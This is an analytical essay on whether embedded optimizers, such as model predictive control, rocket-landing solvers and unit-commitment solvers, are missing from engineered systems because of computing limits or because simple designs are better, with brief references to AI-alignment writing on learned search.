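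A robust design may always have to give up some performance. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives analytical and numerical evidence that large networks with linear dynamics can be robust to changes in their parameters or efficient at tasks such as responding to outside stimuli, but cannot be the best at both. This trade-off doesn't favour designs without optimizers, though, because an engineer who prefers robustness can build that preference into an optimizer by penalizing aggressive plans.

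### Arguments from AI

Writers on AI have their own reasons for preferring designs without some or all kinds of optimizer, though they don't all mean the same thing by the term.

In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint imagines training a neural network to sort lists of whole numbers for a use in which one mistake would kill people. The task is ideal for training, because the right answer is always clear and examples are unlimited. Yet he would not trust the network enough to deploy it, however many tests it passed, because there would always be lists longer than any he had tried. He would first have to understand it piece by piece. He notes that the American aviation regulator likewise wants a description of each subsystem of a new aircraft as well as test results.

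Flint objects to artifacts produced by search, which would include a trained network that does no searching itself. A hand-written solver passes his test, and is one of his own examples of a tidy module. Anyone who cites Flint against embedded optimizers therefore has to add that a simple description of the solver doesn't make the whole plant's behaviour simple.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues against the general-purpose agent. Customers want particular services, he says, and a collection of systems with bounded tasks could provide all of them, including the development of new systems. Engineers could test each component separately, reuse the good ones and have independent systems check one another's proposals. A single agent with broad goals would have to do the same work internally, where it is harder to inspect. His favourite example is a translation system, which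 takes in text and returns text, and could draw on vast knowledge of the world without being an agent.

But many bounded services involve search. In an earlier talk of the same title, Drexler (2018) said that many useful services are agents, such as self-driving cars, which have to plan. He also expects competition to favour direct AI control where speed matters, as in missile guidance and financial trading. For slower strategic decisions, he thinks people will keep control and have AI systems suggest excellent options. A system that finds excellent options is an embedded optimizer, even if a person makes the final choice. Drexler's case is mainly against giving an optimizer a broad goal and the authority to pursue it.

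In a 2022 post on gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, Ivan Vendrov discusses search at run time. He describes a network with 100 kilobytes of working memory that can run at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step. If scoring one plan took 50 million operations, comparing 100 plans would use all 5 billion available. Training favors the most accurate answers within these limits, so Vendrov expects the trained network to use its operations on a better fixed policy instead, perhaps a diffuse bundle of rules of thumb.

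A commenter replied that the network could do both, using learned rules of thumb to make the search much smaller. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. His argument also depends on the computing budget. Comparing 100 plans is a poor use of 5 billion operations but might be a good use of 5 trillion, and a network that can write out intermediate steps before it answers isn't limited to 50 steps. So the argument is a reason to expect less search when computing is scarce, which a defender of the inability hypothesis could accept.

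### Would better verification end the dispute?

If engineers could determine in advance how any optimizer would behave in every situation it might meet, they could reject a controller with Doyle's fault before installing it, and they could safely use a sorting network that nobody understood. A defender of the inability hypothesis could then argue that the critics had been describing unreliable optimizers. To the extent that the critics' objection is unpredictability, the defender would be right, and the two hypotheses would be the same.

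Verification on that scale may never be possible. In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements. DELETED MATERIAL*, which he cut from the 2023 paper, Skogestad notes that exact robustness analysis is NP-hard even for linear systems, so no known method stays fast as the systems grow. He adds that no design method is guaranteed to find the most robust controller. But this difficulty also applies to a large network of PID loops. Engineers can avoid it by checking one loop at a time if the loops don't affect one another much, but Skogestad recommends MPC where they do.

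The first three shortcomings on his list are different because a plant would have to pay for them even with a perfect solver. The cost of a model supports the inferiority hypothesis only if engineers could get an adequate model. Suppose MPC would earn a plant an extra $100,000 a year, but its model would cost $150,000 a year to maintain. The engineers could use MPC but are right not to. If better software cut the upkeep to $50,000, they should switch to MPC, even though the solver was reliable all along.

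The inferiority hypothesis survives in this form, but it depends on what models and simple designs cost, and it is unclear how those costs will change. The same advances that make models cheaper could also make simple designs cheaper. Skogestad suggests, for example, that a tool similar to ChatGPT could propose the initial layout of PID loops for a new plant. He admits that engineers currently have little theory to help them choose a layout and mostly copy patterns from earlier designs.

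A controller also has to be maintained, and a proof that it meets its requirements would not help an operator work out why the plant is behaving oddly or an engineer change one response without disturbing the others. Both tasks are easier when a design's parts have separate functions, though designers can keep much of this advantage by confining the optimizer to one layer.

A wrong objective is the hardest flaw to fix by verification. If the requirements omit something important, an artifact can pass verification and still do harm. Skogestad quotes the control theorist Howard Rosenbrock, who observed that detailed requirements already imply the solution, yet engineers have to write them before they have seen the solution. Carissimo and Korecki (2023), in *Limits of Optimization*, also treat the choice of objective as a limit separate from model accuracy. They add that acting on an optimizer's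 answer can change the system it was modelling, or what its users want. They mainly discuss social systems, where these problems are worse than in a refinery.

A PID loop can have the wrong setpoint and a network can be trained on the wrong objective, but only an embedded optimizer applies its objective afresh to situations nobody examined beforehand. If the heater's penalty leaves out wear, the solver may switch the heater on and off all day in weather its designers never simulated, and every plan it chooses will score best under the stated objective. More open-ended tasks involve more of these situations and make it harder to write down everything that matters.

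## What each explanation predicts and what can confuse the test

Both cases come down to gains and costs, so a simple rule can show where they disagree. An engineer should embed an optimizer when

G > K + V + p × L

G is the gain in performance over the best design without an optimizer, K is the cost of computing and modelling, and V is the cost of verification. The last term is the probability p of a failure that the simpler design would have avoided, times the loss L from that failure. The rule is a simplification, and the numbers in the examples below are invented.

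Suppose that at a refinery G is 100, V is 20, and there is a 1% chance of a failure that would cost 1,000, so p × L is 10. If K is 90, the optimizer leaves the refinery 20 units worse off, but if better computers and software cut K to 10, the refinery ends up 60 units better off.

An airliner might have the same numbers, except that a failure would cost 100,000. The expected loss from failure is then 1,000, so cutting K from 90 to 10 only shrinks the deficit from 1,010 to 930. The airliner needs both cheap computing and much better assurance before an optimizer is worthwhile. With K at 10, p must fall below 0.0007, and with K at 90 even a perfect optimizer would not be worthwhile, because K and V together exceed G.

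According to the inability hypothesis, G was positive all along and the costs were temporary. According to the inferiority hypothesis, either G is zero or negative, or the costs don't fall with progress. The two sides can agree on every number in a given year and still disagree about why K is 90. The refinery's optimizer is worth using once K is below 70. If 75 of the 90 units are spent keeping the model up to date, K would stay above 70 even if computing were free.

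Engineers can also reduce L by adding a backup. In a refinery, the PID loops beneath the MPC layer keep the plant stable if the optimizer fails. If a backup cut the airliner's L to 1,000, the airliner's optimizer would be worth as much as the refinery's, minus the cost of the backup.

### What each hypothesis expects

| Evidence | Inability hypothesis | Inferiority hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption after computing gains | Rises after a lag, mainly where failures are cheap | Hardly changes |
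| Adoption after verification gains | Rises after a lag, mainly where failures are expensive | Hardly changes |
| Persistence of simpler designs | Only in old equipment and in tasks with little to gain | In new products too, even when a reliable optimizer is available |
| Direct comparisons | A reliable optimizer wins after allowing for all costs | The simpler design wins or draws after allowing for all costs |
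| Variation between fields | Optimizers are common where time, hardware, models and proofs posed few problems | Optimizers are common only where simple designs cope badly |

One well-documented exception would refute the strong form of either hypothesis, but testing a weak form requires weighing many cases against one another.

Some of these tests work only in certain fields. If airlines ignored optimizers after computing became cheap, that would be little evidence against inability, because the result in the airliner example stays far below zero until p falls too. Researchers have to work out which obstacle matters most in a field before they look at adoption there.

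Differences between fields are hard to interpret because the two hypotheses often predict optimizers in the same fields. A refinery gives a solver plenty of time, so the inability hypothesis predicts one there. It also has many variables that affect one another, a condition under which Skogestad concedes that simple designs struggle, so the inferiority hypothesis predicts one too. More informative cases would combine strongly interacting variables with fast decisions and expensive failures. In those cases, engineers should have found a way to use optimizers early if the inferiority hypothesis is right, and should have waited if the inability hypothesis is right.

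Direct comparisons have to measure what buyers value. Samad and colleagues report a survey in which people from industry ranked twelve drivers of future improvements. Cost reduction was among the top three in seven of eight sectors, and came first in aerospace, energy and the process industries, though the exact rankings mean little because sectors had as few as two respondents. Control researchers rarely discuss cost reduction as an objective, and usually compare designs on speed of response or tolerance of disturbances. A faster response alone does not show that G is large.

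### Weighing mixed evidence

Suppose researchers find that optimizers spread through one industry within ten years of computing becoming cheap enough. They give this a probability of 0.8 if inability is the main explanation and 0.3 if inferiority is. They also find that engineers in a second industry still choose simple designs for new products long after a reliable solver came on the market. They give this a probability of 0.4 under inability and 0.9 under inferiority.

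Each finding looks informative by itself, but together they barely favor inability over inferiority. Their joint probability is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 under inability and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 under inferiority, a ratio of about 1.2. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of inability is now 54%.

Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor. In *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) trace the method to Harold Jeffreys, who wanted to compare the predictions of two competing scientific theories. Multiplying the starting odds by the Bayes factor gives the updated odds. People with different starting opinions can therefore agree about the strength of the evidence and still reach different conclusions.

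The method can measure support for the claim that nothing changes, which is roughly what the inferiority hypothesis predicts after a technical advance. Ordinary significance tests can reject such a claim but can't show how strongly the data support it. Kass and Raftery give the example of the basketball player Larry Bird, whose shooting percentage ranged from 21% to 92% over 44 games. A model in which his underlying ability never varied fitted the record fairly well, but this could have been because the model was right or because 44 games were too few to show that it was wrong.

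The engineering record can also fail to distinguish the two hypotheses. If an industry redesigns its products every twenty years, both predict little adoption in the first five years after a better solver appears. The probability of no adoption might be 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.99 under the other, so researchers would learn almost nothing from observing it.

The probabilities in the example are judgments, and small changes in them can reverse the conclusion. If the first finding had a probability of 0.5 under inferiority instead of 0.3, the overall ratio would drop from 1.2 to 0.7 and the evidence would favour inferiority. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are independent given each hypothesis. If five refineries had the first result but all followed one supplier's advice, the ratio should be close to the 2.7 that one refinery gives, not the 135 or so that multiplying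 would give.

A ratio near 1 might also mean that neither hypothesis is right everywhere. If inability explains the first industry and inferiority explains the second, this mixed hypothesis gives the two findings a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, more than double what either simple hypothesis gives. But the comparison is unfair if someone matched the explanations to the industries after seeing the results. If the mixed hypothesis says only that one industry is of each kind, and either arrangement is equally likely, the probability falls to 0.42, the average of 0.72 and 0.12. This is only slightly better than inability's 0.32.

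### Old equipment and regulation

A confounder is a factor that could produce the same finding whichever hypothesis is true. It brings the probabilities of the finding under the two hypotheses closer together, so the finding is weaker evidence for either one.

Inertia is probably the most common confounder. Samad and colleagues write that engineers in industry rarely start from scratch. A new controller has to work with the sensors, software, networks and operator screens already in place, and aircraft, process plants and power-generation equipment can run for decades. Suppose a type of equipment lasts 30 years and every unit sold from now on contains an optimizer. With steady replacement, only a third of the units in use will contain one after ten years. Anyone counting installed controllers would then conclude that buyers preferred simple designs, even though they had stopped buying those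 designs ten years earlier.

New sales are a better measure, but inertia affects these too. A new design usually has to compete with one that engineers have refined for years, and Samad and colleagues say that a company will pursue it only if it looks financially worthwhile. An optimizer may therefore lose to an established rival at first, even if it would perform better after as much refinement. Fast-growing industries also tend to spend more on research. Samad and colleagues cite forecasts of annual market growth of about 3.5% for aircraft flight control and 12% for industrial robots. If robot makers adopt optimizers sooner than aircraft makers do, growth could explain part of the difference.

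In the two-industry example, inertia would make simple designs more likely to persist under the inability hypothesis. If it raised that probability from 0.4 to 0.7, the overall ratio would rise from 1.2 to 2.1. This is why defenders of the inability hypothesis like to cite inertia, and why they need independent evidence of how strong it is.

Regulation is harder to classify because some regulatory barriers are cases of inability. If a regulator demands a proof that nobody can supply, engineers can't use the optimizer because they lack the verification methods. If they have the proof but the rules leave no way to submit it, neither inability nor inferiority explains why the optimizer is missing. In an intermediate case, a regulator may accept the proof but take years to examine it. Samad and colleagues note that in commercial aviation, verification and validation (checking that a system meets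 its users' needs) can together take longer than designing the controller.

Comparing products that do similar jobs under different rules helps separate these possibilities. If makers of small drones also avoid optimizers, aviation rules can't be the whole reason that airliners lack them. These rules also don't exclude software just for being complex, since a fault detector that updates its own model in flight passed certification for the Airbus A350.

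### Tasks, publications and definitions

Tasks that need no optimizer can dominate a count of cases. Both hypotheses predict that engineers will leave an optimizer out of a tic-tac-toe program, so its absence gives a Bayes factor of 1, and a million such absences together still give a factor of 1. Samad and colleagues estimate that the world has about 13 billion mobile phones, each with at least half a dozen essential control loops for jobs such as setting the transmission power. Whatever method those loops use, a raw count of control loops would consist mostly of loops in phones. Researchers should count kinds of open-ended task instead.

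Published cases are also a biased sample, because control engineers have more reason to write up a project that worked. Samad and colleagues, for example, present a selection of success stories. Suppose ten companies try an embedded optimizer and it works at five. If four of the successes and one of the failures are published, the published success rate will be 80% when the real rate is 50%. This bias favours the inability hypothesis, since it makes optimizers look better than they are.

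There is also a bias in the other direction. Several members of the industry committee behind that article know of successful products whose control methods the manufacturers never publicized, sometimes to keep them confidential. If some of those methods were optimizers, the public record understates adoption. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

Surveys avoid some of these problems but have others. When 66 members of the committee rated control technologies in 2018, 91% said PID control had a high impact and 62% said the same of MPC. These figures measure reputation, and Samad and colleagues concluded from the survey that respondents did not fully know where companies use advanced methods.

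Definitions can shift to suit the argument. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. A defender could count Skogestad's pump controllers, which settle at the cheapest flow without comparing any plans, and report that optimizers are everywhere. A critic could call MPC just another kind of feedback and report that they are rare. A fixed definition prevents this but leaves some borderline cases, such as a solver that has time to improve its previous plan only once before each action. The safest approach is to classify such cases both ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

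### When the search moves to design time

Engineers can sometimes use an optimizer's answers without shipping the optimizer. Amortized optimization does the heavy computing beforehand and reuses the results many times. The heater table from the start of this discussion is a small example. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) covers the version in which a machine-learning model learns to predict the answers. In one of its examples, on images, a trained network produced answers to 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, whereas a solver needed 8 seconds to reach the same quality.

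The saving depends on how many decisions the network makes. If training takes 10 hours of computing and the network saves 10 milliseconds per decision, it has to make 3.6 million decisions to break even. A controller that acts every tenth of a second reaches that number in about four days, but one that acts once a minute takes almost seven years.

Explicit MPC is one classical version in control engineering. For a linear plant with a quadratic penalty and linear limits, engineers can divide all possible conditions into regions and store a simple formula for each. The running controller finds the right region and applies its formula. *Accounting for Optimal Control in the Sizing of Isolated Hybrid Renewable Energy Systems* (2026) describes this as trading computation for storage. The storage required can be enormous because the number of regions may grow exponentially with the number of limits.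 If each limit can be either active or inactive, 10 limits allow up to 1,024 regions and 40 allow up to about a trillion.

A neural network can replace the stored regions. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends this where MPC performs well enough and its only drawback is computing time. But *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation of Nonlinear Time-Optimal Model Predictive Control* (2026) warns that a network that only imitates MPC may break limits that MPC would have stayed within.

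*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the network's errors as a disturbance that the original controller must tolerate. Suppose the heater can run at any power from 0 to 4 kilowatts, and the network's answer is always within 0.2 kilowatts of the solver's. The engineer restricts the solver to powers from 0.2 to 3.8 kilowatts, so that the network's answer is always a power the heater can deliver. In the heater's model, the errors could shift the temperature by up to 0.2 degrees after one quarter-hour and by up to 1 degree after five. If the room must stay below 21 °C, the plan has to keep it below 20.8 °C after one quarter-hour and below 20 °C after five. In a system where existing errors grew by half at each step, the margin after five steps would be 2.6 degrees.

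The engineer also has to prove that the network stays within 0.2 kilowatts of the solver's answer. Suppose that neither the solver's answer nor the network's changes by more than 1 kilowatt per degree, that the network is within 0.1 kilowatts at every training example, and that no temperature is more than 0.05 degrees from an example. The error then cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2 kilowatts. Over a range of 10 degrees, this takes about 100 examples. With four quantities instead of one, an equally fine grid needs 100 million examples, so training brings back much of the exponential growth. Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrated their method in a simulation of a chemical reactor with four such quantities.

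Amortized optimization allows a third outcome, in which engineers use an optimizer's answers to train a copy and leave the optimizer itself out of the product. In the refinery example, if K is 90, with 80 for computing while the plant runs and 10 for the model, embedding the optimizer loses 20 units. A trained copy might capture 90 of the 100 units of gain and cost 10 for training, 10 for the model, 20 for verification and 10 in expected failures. The net gain would be 40, so the engineers would ship the copy.

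Engineers' later choices are more informative. If computing time no longer matters, the embedded optimizer is worth 60 and the copy only 50. Engineers who then switch to the optimizer were using the copy to get around inability. Those who keep the copy because it is easier to check or understand found run-time search inferior, although they still valued its answers. The published motives so far fit inability better. The survey gives computing time as the reason for copying MPC, and Alsmeier and colleagues add that a copy could make formal verification possible.

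Copies also have lasting weaknesses. Amos says they usually can't match the accuracy of standard solvers, and that they work best when the problems are similar and the answers vary smoothly from one to the next. Both conditions are less likely in open-ended tasks. To compensate, the product can check each predicted answer and call a slower solver when the answer is poor, or it can start from the network's guess and search for a better answer. Either design puts an embedded optimizer back into the product, even if it runs less often or for less time.

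Beren Millidge applies the same distinction to AI safety in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer searches at run time, and with enough computing power its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer extends patterns from its training data and becomes unreliable far outside that data. Millidge notes that almost all current machine learning is amortized, but that systems which do search tend to be hybrids, like the Go program AlphaGo, in which learned networks guide the search. He expects advanced AI to be a hybrid too, relying mostly on amortization, though he is very unsure.

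A trained copy could also learn to search internally. Hubinger and colleagues expect training that penalizes long computations to discourage this and training that favours short programs to encourage it. In their example of a long maze, a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn. Vendrov and Millidge both think a single pass through today's networks leaves little room for a powerful search, but Millidge adds that one could form across several passes.

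## Whether adoption followed faster computing

If slow computers kept engineers from using embedded optimizers, optimizers should have appeared first in slow processes and spread to faster ones as solvers improved. Model predictive control (MPC) roughly followed that order. It began in oil refineries and power plants, where a controller may have a minute to compute its next move. It reached car engines, where a controller has a fraction of a second, more than forty years later. But many slow plants still do not use MPC, although computers have been fast enough for it since the 1980s. The inability hypothesis does not easily explain why.

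### Refineries

Control theorists described MPC before anyone used it. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) cites a textbook that had described the procedure by 1967. Engineers at Shell first applied their own version, dynamic matrix control, in 1973.

The algorithm that Shell published in 1979 left out the limits on valves, temperatures and flows. Without limits, the best plan follows from a fixed formula, so the algorithm did not have to search while it ran. Engineers could use design-time optimization, doing the heavy computation, a matrix inversion, in advance and storing only the numbers that gave the first move. Once limits matter, the formula depends on which limits the plan reaches, and the controller has to determine that at run time. In 1983 Shell engineers described a version that solved a quadratic program at each step, which means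 that it searched the plans within the limits for the one with the lowest squared penalty. The problem was convex, and standard commercial software could solve it.

Refineries cared about limits because they earn the most when running close to them. Suppose a column earns $50,000 more a year for each degree hotter it runs, up to a limit of 200 °C. If its temperature swings by 4 degrees, the operators have to aim for 196 °C. A controller that cuts the swing to 1 degree lets them aim for 199 °C and earn another $150,000 a year. The developers of IDCOM, a rival to Shell's method, reported a gain of that size from one refinery column in the 1970s.

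According to Skogestad, MPC was common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s. Qin and Badgwell surveyed the companies that sold it, which reported more than 4,600 applications installed through 1999, over twice the total of five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67% of the applications that the vendors classified. These counts are rough because each vendor decided for itself what an application was. A controller for one variable could count the same as one with 603 outputs and 283 inputs, and several thousand copies of an engine controller might count as one. The totals also leave out systems that companies such as Eastman Chemical developed for themselves.

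Other things had improved besides computing. The developers of MPC found quicker ways to fit a model to plant tests, which made models much cheaper. From the late 1980s, some products also ranked the limits by importance, so that when no plan could satisfy them all, the controller could drop the least important ones. LQG control needs no search at run time, yet it had little impact on the process industries after its invention in the 1960s. Qin and Badgwell list several reasons, including that it ignored limits and handled model errors poorly, but they suspect that the most important may have been cultural, since plant engineers had either never encountered LQG or thought it impractical.

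By 1999, computing speed can hardly have been the main concern in refineries. Some vendors still used approximate solvers, which Qin and Badgwell found hard to justify in plants with so much time to compute. Refiners took up MPC soon after computers could run it, as the inability hypothesis predicts, but models were also getting cheaper and solvers more dependable, so faster computing can't explain all of the adoption.

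### Car engines

Cars are a better test than chemical plants of whether adoption followed faster computing. Di Cairano (2012), in *An Industry Perspective on MPC in Large Volumes Applications*, points out that chemical plants are expensive and slow, and that each control system usually serves a single plant. A carmaker copies one controller into many vehicles. If MPC needs a processor that costs $5 more, the difference is negligible for a refinery but adds up to $5 million for a company that makes a million cars. A $2 million model, however, is a serious expense for one plant but comes to $2 per car when spread over a million cars.

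*Model Predictive Control of Turbocharged Gasoline Engines for Mass Production* (Bemporad, Bernardini and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that General Motors developed with ODYS, which supplied the core MPC software. The controller has to deliver the torque the driver wants while burning as little fuel as possible. It can adjust the throttle, the timing of the intake and exhaust valves, and the wastegate, which lets exhaust gas bypass the turbocharger. Many combinations of settings give the same torque, but some burn more fuel than others. The engine is nonlinear, so the engineers fitted several linear models to test data, and the controller switches between them as conditions change. At every sampling instant, it uses the current model to solve an optimization problem.

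This is clearly an embedded optimizer, and the two companies tested it on the processors used in production cars. The paper, published in April 2018, describes the engines as scheduled for production from that year, so it documents a firm plan rather than sales. It also reports better fuel economy and drivability than more classical controllers achieve, but that claim comes from the people who built the system.

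General Motors may have wanted MPC because of stricter emission standards rather than faster processors. *Real-Time Predictive Control for SI Engines Using Linear Parameter-Varying Models*, by Majecki, van der Molen and colleagues, including several from General Motors, starts from those standards. They led to engines with more parts to adjust, and these parts affect one another, so separate control loops for each part became harder to design well. The gain from an optimizer was therefore rising while the cost of computing fell.

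Suppose the gain G rises from 40 to 100 while the cost K of computing and modelling falls from 90 to 30, and verification and expected failures together cost 20 throughout. The optimizer goes from 70 units worse than the simple design to 50 units better. If only the gain or only the cost had changed, it would still be 10 units worse. An engineer who looked only at the date of adoption could credit either change, although both were needed. The inferiority hypothesis also allows for optimizers where simple designs perform poorly, so the engine controller is weaker evidence for inability than its timing suggests.

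Nonlinear MPC, which uses one nonlinear model instead of a set of linear ones, needs more computing and was further from production. *In-Vehicle Realization of Nonlinear MPC for Gasoline Two-Stage Turbocharging Airpath Control* reports tests in a modified production car, on rollers and on a test track. The controller ran on prototyping hardware, which a carmaker would have to replace with hardware cheap enough for cars it sells.

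### Landing a rocket

A rocket stage that lands on its engines must reach zero speed at exactly zero height. If it stops too high, it starts to climb, and the only option is to cut the engines and fall. Blackmore (2017) writes in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* that engineers have had a general solution for motion in one dimension since the 1960s. A simple case needs only a formula. Suppose the stage is falling straight down at 100 metres per second and its engine slows it by 20 metres per second every second. It needs 5 seconds and 250 metres to stop, so the engine should light at 250 metres. If it lights at 260, the stage stops 10 metres above the ground.

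Wind makes the real problem three-dimensional. Blackmore, who worked on these landings at SpaceX, says a Falcon 9 first stage must land within about 10 metres of its target on a ship and 30 metres on land. The stage must move sideways, then arrive upright and at rest without running out of propellant. Its computer has a fraction of a second to find a trajectory. The stage will crash if the computer doesn't find one in time, and may crash if the trajectory uses too much propellant.

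For a long time the problem was hard to solve because it isn't convex. A large rocket engine can't run at very low power. If it can run only between 40% and 100% of full thrust, it can push left or right at 40%, but the average of those two is zero thrust, which is outside that range.

Between 2007 and 2010, researchers published a way around this for Mars landings. Açıkmeşe (2024), in *Convex Optimization-based Trajectory Planning and Control*, sets out the method, which he helped to invent and which engineers call lossless convexification. At each moment the solver chooses both a thrust and an allowance. The allowance must be between 40% and 100%, the thrust can be anything up to the allowance, and the rocket pays fuel for the whole allowance. In symbols, with **u** for the thrust and σ for the allowance, the original rule

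40% ≤ |**u**| ≤ 100%

becomes

|**u**| ≤ σ and 40% ≤ σ ≤ 100%

The new rule is convex because it permits the blend of the two sideways pushes, which is now no thrust with an allowance of 40%. This could let the solver plan thrusts that the engine can't produce, but Açıkmeşe gives a theorem that, under certain conditions on the rocket's dynamics and the landing requirements, the best plan always uses its full allowance. Roughly, this is because the problem counts the whole allowance as fuel used, so pushing harder in the most useful direction adds nothing to the fuel count. The solution to the easier problem is therefore also a solution to the original one, and a solver can find it within a known number of steps.

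Flight tests followed quickly. Between 2012 and 2014 a test rocket flew trajectories that engineers had computed beforehand, then ones that its onboard computer calculated in flight, and finally ones calculated in flight while the rocket found its position from images of the ground. Dueri and colleagues, whose solver ran on three flights, report that the rocket could fly more than 2.5 times as far sideways as before. As far as they knew, nobody had previously relied on an embedded convex optimizer to control such a large vehicle safely.

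By 2016 SpaceX had landed Falcon 9 stages on land and at sea. Its engineers generated the flight code with CVXGEN, a tool by Mattingley and Boyd that writes a solver for one kind of problem. Blue Origin had also landed a rocket several times, but Blackmore names no solver for it, so we can't use the two companies to compare landing with and without an optimizer.

Rocket landing fits the prediction that faster computing helps mainly where failures do little harm. A failed landing destroys the stage, but without a landing system SpaceX would have thrown the stage away after one flight anyway. Suppose a stage is worth $30 million, and carrying landing legs and spare propellant costs $5 million per flight. If a crash hurts nobody, the system breaks even when one landing in six succeeds. SpaceX could therefore start using an optimizer with much less assurance than an airline would need. This reasoning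 doesn't apply to a Mars lander, because a crash ends the mission.

NASA also needs a solver that plans the rocket's orientation, which matters if the lander has to keep a camera or laser scanner pointed at the ground to avoid hazards. The solver in the 2013 tests planned only position. Including orientation makes the problem nonconvex again, and this time it can't be rewritten exactly as a convex problem, so the solver works on a series of convex approximations. Sprague's *Onboard decision-making record*, a University of Washington article, reports that in 2023 a team there became the first to meet NASA's requirement of an answer in under a second on its flight computer. An earlier algorithm for the same problem had run in flight without steering the rocket. NASA planned to let the new one steer a test rocket in 2025.

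Açıkmeşe reports that Blue Origin built its lunar landing guidance on the convex method, adding its own features, and that other new companies are choosing the method as their starting point.

### Better algorithms and faster processors

A better processor or a better algorithm can make a solver faster, and on spacecraft the algorithm has probably mattered more. The University of Washington team cut the solving time by more than a factor of five on the same NASA computer, so none of that gain came from hardware. They also shrank the program about a hundredfold. NASA's existing solver had over 600,000 lines of code, which is a lot to check before using it to land a spacecraft.

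Dueri and colleagues also measured the effect of software alone, on a desktop computer. Their tool converts a general solver into one tailored to a single type of problem, leaving out every multiplication by zero and most of the decisions about what to compute next. For small landing problems, the tailored version was about twice as fast. With around 2,000 variables, the advantage nearly vanished because the program was too long to fit in the processor's fast memory.

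Better solving methods save more time when the plan is long. Qin and Badgwell report that the solving time for many industrial MPC products grew with the cube of the number of moves in the plan, although methods already existed whose time grew only in proportion to that number. Going from 10 moves to 30 multiplies the time by 27 with the older methods and by 3 with the newer ones. Most vendors had not adopted the newer methods by 1999 and were selling thousands of controllers with inefficient solvers. The spread of MPC through refineries therefore probably owed more to hardware than to better solving methods.

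### Choosing which power plants to run

Electricity grid operators already had an optimizer, and faster solvers gave them a better one. Each day, a grid operator decides which power plants to run the next day, a problem known as unit commitment. Suppose demand is 120 megawatts for one hour and three plants are available.

| Plant | Output when running | Cost per megawatt-hour | Fixed cost of running |
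|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 100 MW | $20 | None |
| B | 50 to 100 MW | $30 | $1,000 |
| C | 0 to 20 MW | $60 | None |

For many years operators relied on Lagrangian relaxation. This method sets a trial price for power, works out separately for each plant whether it would pay to run at that price, and raises or lowers the price until supply meets demand. Below $40 only plant A runs, and it supplies 100 megawatts. Above $40 plant B covers its fixed cost and also runs at full power, bringing supply to 200. No price yields the 120 megawatts needed, so the operator has to adjust the answer using a rule of thumb. Running both plants at reduced power costs $3,900.

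Mixed-integer programming treats each on-off decision as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and searches the combinations directly. It finds that A and C together cost only $3,200. Three plants have eight combinations, but 100 plants have more than a million trillion trillion, so the solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one. It does this by allowing plants to be partly on, which quickly gives a lower limit on the cost of a whole group of combinations. If that limit is above the cost of the best plan so far, the solver skips the group.

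PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, switched to mixed-integer programming in the mid-2000s, and other American operators did the same. The change fits the inability hypothesis in one respect, since operators wanted better answers and switched when solvers could provide them. But the earlier method also searched at run time, so the switch shows that operators value a better optimizer but provides little evidence about whether an optimizer beats a good design without one.

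### How long adoption took

The other histories allow a rough estimate of the adoption lag.

| Task | Solver fast enough by | Routine use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MPC in refineries | 1983 | End of the 1980s | About 6 years |
| Linear MPC in car engines | 2010 | 2018, if General Motors kept to its schedule | About 8 years |
| Rocket landing | 2013 | 2016 | About 3 years |
| Linear MPC in most other process industries | 1983 | Not by 2023 | At least 40 years |

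The dates in the second column mark when someone reported a working solver, but other choices are possible. The refinery solver may have been fast enough some years before 1983, which would lengthen the lag. The date for engines comes from Mattingley and Boyd, but car processors are slower than desktop ones, so the true lag may be shorter. The year 2016 is also early to call rocket landing routine, because SpaceX had only recently begun to succeed at it.

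Moving these dates by a few years would not close the gap between the first three rows and the last one. Choosing only cases in which optimizers were eventually adopted guarantees that every lag is finite. Airliners, which still fly on PID loops, would add another long lag.

### Slow plants that still do without

Skogestad reports that outside refining and petrochemicals, simple control elements remain the main tool for advanced control in most process industries, and that MPC has spread much more slowly than people expected in the 1990s. Lack of computing power can't be the reason, because many of these plants are about as slow as refineries and can keep PID loops underneath as a backup, as refineries do.

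The cost of models is a better explanation. Suppose a model costs $100,000 to build and $20,000 a year to maintain. A large column that gains $150,000 a year from MPC recovers the building cost in about nine months, after paying for maintenance. A column a tenth of the size gains $15,000 a year, which doesn't cover the maintenance. A plant with only the smaller column is right to keep its simple controllers, as the inferiority hypothesis predicts, at least until models get much cheaper.

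A defender of inability could blame a shortage of MPC specialists, but that doesn't explain why plants choose simple designs if expertise in those is scarce too. Craig and colleagues warned in their 2011 review that universities were hiring fewer specialists in process control, so fewer people in industry would know what advanced control could do, and many plants would run worse than they could. Skogestad quotes Myke King, an industrial control engineer, who thinks skill in applying the simple designs is now even harder to find than an appreciation of their advantages. The defender could also argue that other industries may only lack a convincing example. Craig and colleagues add that a few well-publicized successes can be enough to change an industry, as happened in cement, where model-based control and optimization had brought savings at more than 300 installations.

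Nonlinear MPC has spread even less. Qin and Badgwell counted only 93 nonlinear applications, about 2% of their total. These were typically much smaller than the linear ones, a difference they attributed to the computing load. Solvers became faster over the next two decades, but Skogestad wrote in 2023 that nonlinear MPC still had little use in the process industry after some 30 years of academic work. This suggests that computing load was not the only obstacle. New applications in the industry still mostly use linear models fitted to plant tests and algorithms that vendors developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Skogestad finds this strange, because the tests are slow and expensive and a nonlinear model based on physics could replace them.

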